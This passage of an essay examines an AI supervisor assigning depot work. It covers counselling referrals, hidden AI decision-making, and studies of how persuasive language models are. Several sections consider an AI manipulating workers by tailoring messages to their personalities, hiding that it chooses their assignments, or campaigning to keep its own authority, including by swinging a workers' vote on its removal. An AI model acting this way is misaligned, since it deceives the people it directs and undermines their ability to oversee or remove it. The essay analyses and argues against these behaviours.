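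Petesch and Chichester also advise managers to deal with what employees do instead of speculating about why they do it. This is good advice for the depot too, where the company can treat the worker's missed turn to unload simply as a missed turn. Similarly, the EEOC says that when employees won't see a doctor about a suspected medical problem, the employer can hold them to the same performance standard as everyone else.

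### When a referral is defensible

Information is the easiest kind of referral to justify. The company can give it to all 200 workers before the AI starts work, so that nobody receives it as a response to a complaint. Some of it can be compulsory, such as how to use the scanner or report a dangerous order. The company should test only what workers know, and it should tell them about the AI's known faults, even if some then trust the AI less.

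A programme to reduce aversion is much harder to defend, unless the worker wants to take part. A worker who wishes that messages from the scanner didn't make her anxious can reasonably ask for help, just as someone afraid of flying can take a course for it. But if the company requires the programme because she objected, it is using its power over her job to change her opinion of that power.

The first condition for suggesting counselling is a sign of distress unrelated to the objection. The AI can ask itself whether it would suggest help to a worker who said the same things but had no complaint about AI. It would if she said that she hadn't slept for a week or couldn't see the point of going on, but not if she said only that she wouldn't take orders from a machine, even if she shouted it. The AI should also go by what she chooses to tell it, and not search her messages for signs of illness.

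She must also be free to decline. The EEOC's *Enforcement Guidance on Disability-Related Inquiries and Medical Examinations of Employees* calls a company health programme voluntary if the employer neither requires people to take part nor penalises those who don't. The Iowa Department of Administrative Services applies the same principle to state employees. Supervisors can recommend counselling but never order it, and nobody can be disciplined for refusing. An AI supervisor should have no more power than that. It should make the offer once, because a suggestion that appears on the scanner every morning starts to feel like an order.

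A human outside the chain of command should provide the counselling. The EEOC lets EAP counsellors ask about an employee's medical conditions only if they don't act for the employer, are barred from telling decision-makers what they learn, and have no power over her employment. The depot's AI fails the first condition because it works for the company. It probably fails the other two as well, because it keeps the records that managers read and assigns her work. So it shouldn't try to counsel her itself, but it can tell her that a confidential service exists and how to reach a person there.

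The referral must have no connection to discipline, but the two can easily mix. GovInfo's *Prohibited personnel practices*, the text of an American statute on federal employees, lists "a decision to order psychiatric testing or examination" as a personnel action, alongside reassignments and disciplinary measures. At the depot, the AI shouldn't record whether a worker accepted the offer, and the shift manager shouldn't be able to find out. Otherwise a refusal could be used months later as evidence that she didn't want to improve.

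The company has to deal with her objection whether or not she accepts help. The AI should pass the objection to a human separately and leave out any remark about her state of mind. A manager who reads that she "objects to AI direction and seems stressed" could easily respond only to the stress.

The AI can act without her consent if she appears to be in immediate danger. If she tells it that she is going to hurt herself, it should alert someone who can reach her at once, for the same reason Mill's bystander may stop the man at the bridge. That justifies getting her help, but not sharing what she said with the people who decide about her job.

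## Explanation, persuasion and concealment

The AI could try to persuade the depot worker to accept its authority instead of sending her to a course or a counsellor, or the company could arrange things so that she no longer notices the AI. Both approaches aim to end her resentment while the AI keeps its authority, and only some ways of doing this are honest.

### Where the line falls

An explanation gives someone reasons she can assess, and reject if she finds them poor. Manipulation changes what she thinks or does in a way she would object to if she knew about it. For an AI supervisor, concealment means hiding from her that an AI is making the decisions.

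The worker might object to anything the AI said to her, so the test for manipulation has to be about how the AI tries to influence her. A useful comparison is a human supervisor whose authority she accepts. She wouldn't mind if he told her how many lorries were waiting, but she would probably mind if he searched her old messages to find out what makes her feel guilty.

A message can be true and still be manipulative. Suppose the AI wants a worker to help two colleagues who are struggling with a heavy crate. It tells her about them but leaves out that a third colleague is already on the way. What it said is accurate, but she would be angry to learn why it left that out. An honest explanation includes the facts that count against what the speaker wants, at least when they might change the listener's mind.

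### Four ways of talking to the worker

The AI could explain the rota honestly, including how many people unloading needs, whose turn it is and how it counts turns. She can check all of this. But she objects to who gave the order, so the AI would also have to explain who appointed it, what the shift manager can change, and why the depot no longer has a dispatcher. If the main reason was to save the dispatcher's wages, she may resent the arrangement more after hearing it. That wouldn't mean the explanation had failed, because her objection would be better informed.

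The AI could also tailor its message to her personality. If her messages suggest that she hates letting people down, it tells her that her colleagues are counting on her. It tells a competitive colleague that nobody unloads faster. Both statements may be true, but the AI chose them for their effect on the listener. Writing to her in her first language is also tailoring, but she would welcome it, and it would work just as well if the AI told her it was doing so.

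Tailoring a message to someone's personality may have little effect anyway. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) cites research in which AI-written political adverts were more persuasive when they matched the reader's personality, though the individual effects were small. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals for donations beat generic ones in one study but not in the other, and appeals aimed at the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones. An AI that misjudged the depot worker's personality might have done better with the plain facts.

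Suppose instead that the scanner speaks in a warm voice and calls itself Emma. The name deceives nobody if everyone knows that Emma is an AI, but it conceals the fact if new recruits think Emma is a dispatcher in another building. It is close to manipulation if the voice says it is worried about a worker when nothing in the system resembles worry. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which a charity chatbot's emotional language and personality changed people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on their donations. The worker might likewise grow fonder of Emma but remain just as unwilling to unload. If the experiment by Yam and colleagues is a guide, she might also resent Emma's criticism more.

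Finally, the shift manager could read out the AI's decisions, which is honest as long as he tells her that the system put her on unloading. If he lets her believe that he made the choice, the company is deceiving her about the one thing she objects to. Since she accepts orders from people, this deception would probably work better on her than anything the AI could say.

### A company that hid its AI

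*The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar month-long field experiment at a large financial company in Asia, with 265 recently hired employees who phoned borrowers with overdue loans. Every day each employee received an email that quoted mistakes from the previous day's calls and suggested better wording. An AI system or one of six experienced managers wrote the feedback after reviewing five calls per employee.

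In its emails, the company also told some employees that their feedback came from "the AI feedback system" and others that it came from a manager in the quality control department, regardless of the true source. About half the employees were therefore given false information about who was assessing them. This let Tong and colleagues separate the effect of using an AI from the effect of telling employees that an AI was assessing them.

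| Who wrote the feedback | Whom the email named | Average collected per employee per day (local currency) |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Manager | 10,489 |
| Manager | AI | 9,994 |
| AI | AI | 11,212 |
| AI | Manager | 11,882 |

Employees who received the AI's feedback collected 12.9% more than those who received a manager's, averaged over both labels. Those who believed the feedback came from an AI collected 5.4% less than those who believed it came from a manager, averaged over both real sources. The AI pointed out about 24 mistakes per email, compared with 11 for managers, and employees who received its feedback corrected more mistakes. But in a survey afterwards, employees who had seen the AI label trusted the feedback less and worried more about losing their jobs to AI.

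For an honest company, the relevant comparison is between the first and third rows of the table, which shows that AI feedback raised collections by 6.9%. The gain rises to 13.3% if the company is willing to lie and compares the first row with the last, so nearly half of the larger gain depends on the lie.

Telling people lowered collections mainly among the newest employees. Those with less than about four months' service collected roughly 800 a day less when the email named an AI. Tong and colleagues found no clear difference among those with longer service. They suggest that established employees feel safer because they have contacts in the firm. But everyone in the experiment had been there for seven months at most, and staff turnover in call centres is high, so the people who stayed may have differed from the start. The comparison also rests on four small groups, which is weak evidence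 that the effect disappears.

The experiment measured money collected, not resentment itself. Neither the AI nor the managers gave orders, and the human resources department made all decisions about promotion and dismissal. Employees under an AI that could dismiss them might react more strongly to the label.

### The temptation to conceal

Tong and colleagues suggest that companies could have human managers pass on the AI's feedback, so that employees see the manager as its source. They regard the loss from disclosure as pure waste, because they think employees distrusted feedback that was better. By this reasoning, hiding the AI would even be kind to employees. An employer could go further and choose whichever label suits the message, attributing feedback to a human and pay decisions to an AI, since people in the Minecraft experiment reacted mildly to low pay from an AI.

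The employees' fears were more reasonable than this suggests. Tong and colleagues treat the fear of replacement as a psychological bias, because the company was using the AI to help employees, not replace them. But they accept in a footnote that call-centre agents have a valid concern, as a quarter of operators were considering AI replacements. An employee can reasonably want to be told that a system is learning what makes a good call, even if its advice helps her today.

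She also can't consent to an arrangement that her employer hides from her, just as job applicants couldn't consent when Luna didn't tell them it was an AI. Concealment would be worse at the depot because the worker has already said she doesn't want to take orders from a machine, and the company would be using her trust in the shift manager to get around that refusal.

Concealment also makes it harder for her to challenge the assignment. If she thinks the manager chose her for unloading, she will ask him why, and he will have to either admit that he doesn't know or make something up. She won't ask to see how the AI counts turns. If 30 colleagues have the same complaint, each may blame the manager's favouritism, and nobody will look for a fault in the system.

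Tong and colleagues did not measure what a company loses when an employee discovers the hidden AI. Suppose that hiding it is worth 800 a day for her first three months and nothing after that. If she later finds out and collects 10% less, a loss of about 1,200 a day, the company loses the whole gain within two months of the discovery. The 10% is a guess. On these figures, the benefit ends after three months, but the company has to keep the secret for as long as she works there. The secret seems unlikely to last at a depot with 200 people and a manager who reads from a screen.

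A company can disclose honestly and still limit the loss. Tong and colleagues also recommend telling employees what the AI is for and what it covers. A binding promise about jobs would address the fear of replacement more directly than a reassuring message, if the company means to keep that promise.

### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union has required chatbots and other interactive AI systems to tell users that they are dealing with an AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that this requirement applies whatever the system's risk classification, so it would cover the depot's AI even if that system isn't classified as high-risk. Lexology's *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations* notes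 that the duty falls on the providers of systems designed to interact directly with people, and that it doesn't apply if the AI's involvement is obvious from the context.

Emma would therefore have to identify herself as an AI to anyone who might reasonably take her for a person. The rule probably doesn't cover the manager who reads out the AI's decisions, because the AI itself doesn't interact with the worker.

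Other European rules apply to some of these cases. The GDPR requires organisations to tell people about the automated decisions it covers, which probably don't include assigning someone to an afternoon of unloading. The AI Act will require employers to inform workers before they use a high-risk system at work, but that duty has been postponed to December 2027. The Act already bans AI systems that use deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques, though only if these seriously distort people's decisions and are likely to cause significant harm. Manipulating someone into an extra shift would seldom meet that standard.

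So a company could comply with all of this and still mislead the worker. Even where a label is compulsory, she can read "You are talking to an AI" without learning that the AI chose her assignment or that nobody checked the choice. She needs to know what the AI decides and who can give her a different answer.

### Robots that need someone to move

An AI that has been open about what it is still has to decide how to ask people to cooperate. In *Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots*, Babel, Kraus and Baumann (2021) compared fifteen approaches a robot could take when a person is in its way. In one online experiment, 61 people, mostly students, imagined putting luggage into a station locker when a cleaning robot needed the space. In the other, 93 people imagined preparing for a party when a robot needed to vacuum the kitchen. Each participant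 considered five approaches and reported whether they would move and how acceptable they found the robot's behaviour.

The comparison robot made no special effort. It waited in silence at the station, and in the kitchen it said only that it would like to continue vacuuming.

| Approach | Willingness to move, station | Willingness to move, kitchen | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite request | Higher | Higher | About the same |
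| Explanation or benefit to the person | Higher | Higher | About the same |
| Command | No higher | Higher | Lower |
| Threat | Higher | No higher | Lower |

Babel and colleagues expected harsh approaches, which also included nagging and driving up close, to be unpopular but effective. They were unpopular, but as a group they got less compliance than the polite ones. An appeal to pity, in which the robot called itself a poor cleaner, also did badly at the station. In the kitchen, nine participants wrote that they would switch off a robot that treated them harshly.

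At the station, people's willingness to move for the robot had no clear connection with how acceptable they found it. In the kitchen, where the robot was supposed to be theirs, people who found it more acceptable were also more willing to move. A depot is more like the station, because the workers don't own the AI and can't switch it off. If the worker goes to the lorries after a blunt order, the company has learned little about whether she accepts the AI.

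Participants only said what they intended to do, and only about 20 to 30 people judged each approach. Stepping aside for a vacuum cleaner is also a much smaller demand than taking direction from one all day. Still, the results give an AI supervisor no reason to think that threats would work better than a polite request with a reason.

### How persuasive language models are

A language model can keep arguing, unlike Babel and colleagues' robots, which had a sentence or two to make their case. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, December 2025) found no overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans (effect size 0.02), although results varied widely between studies. In newer experiments with stronger models and better human opponents, the AI was more persuasive.

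In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. Members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and rated it again. The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000, but the AI still moved people's ratings 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

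The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across conditions, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners could hardly tell which partners had made more things up.

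An AI supervisor that answers a depot worker's objection with dozens of facts may not be explaining anything. Even if she could check each fact given an afternoon, she can't while a lorry is waiting. The depot could limit the AI to short replies with two or three facts and a link to the records, which would give her a fairer chance to disagree.

But short replies may do less to limit the AI's influence on what she does. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models urge people to sign real petitions. A conversation raised the share who signed by up to 19.7 percentage points in the main comparisons. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and supplying information about the issue was the least effective of the eight strategies for getting people to sign.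 A supervisor AI might therefore get the worker to unload without changing her mind about it. However, signing a petition takes little effort, and none of these people had told the AI that it had no right to direct them.

The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) reports that extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive and instructions alone made them up to 27% more persuasive, but that the models also became less accurate. An employer that instructs its AI supervisor to "get staff on board" could therefore make it both more convincing and less truthful.

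Telling people that an AI wrote a message doesn't solve this problem. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that such labels haven't so far been found to make messages less persuasive. In the call centre the label did reduce what people learned, so its effect probably depends on what is at stake for them. Disclosure protects the worker from concealment but may still leave her open to manipulation.

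Persuasion also wears off. When the researchers asked people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. But an AI supervisor talks to the same people on every shift and could persuade them again.

### Should an AI argue for its own authority?

People will ask an AI supervisor about its role, so it can't avoid the subject. When a worker asks why she should take orders from it, the AI can tell her who appointed it, what it decides, how often it has been wrong and who could remove it. It can also pass on the company's reasons for appointing it, making clear that they are the company's. It would be campaigning if it gave only the facts in its favour, raised the matter uninvited, returned to it after she had heard enough, or worked out which of her colleagues were wavering.

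A human manager may campaign to keep his job, and few people would find that sinister. But he has to persuade people one at a time, and they can argue back on roughly equal terms. The depot's AI could hold 200 conversations at once, and it keeps the records that both sides need. Because it also decides who gets the heavy lorries, even a gentle argument from it may sound like a warning.

Suppose the company lets the workers vote on whether to keep the AI, and 110 are against it and 90 in favour. The AI would only have to persuade 11 of its opponents to win by 101 to 99. It would keep the job even if those 11 drifted back to their old opinions over the following months. The company would also have lost the best evidence it could get of what its workers think.

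Silence can also mislead people. If a rumour spreads that the AI gives women the heaviest lorries, and the records contradict it, the AI should correct the rumour. It should be just as quick to correct a false claim that flatters it. If injuries have fallen since it took over, the workers should know that before they vote. The AI can publish the figures for both periods, along with anything else that changed, such as new lifting equipment. Someone from the company should then argue for keeping the AI, because a person can face the workers and answer for what he promises. Likewise, the prime minister could have made the speech that Diella gave in its own defence.

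The company shouldn't rely on the model to decline a request to campaign. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment from August 2025 in which four leading models agreed to argue for an assigned political position in every conversation. Those models are now old, but a company can easily test its own by having one person ask for help with a speech in favour of keeping the AI and another ask for help with a petition to remove it. The AI should give both people the same facts and decline to write persuasive text for either.
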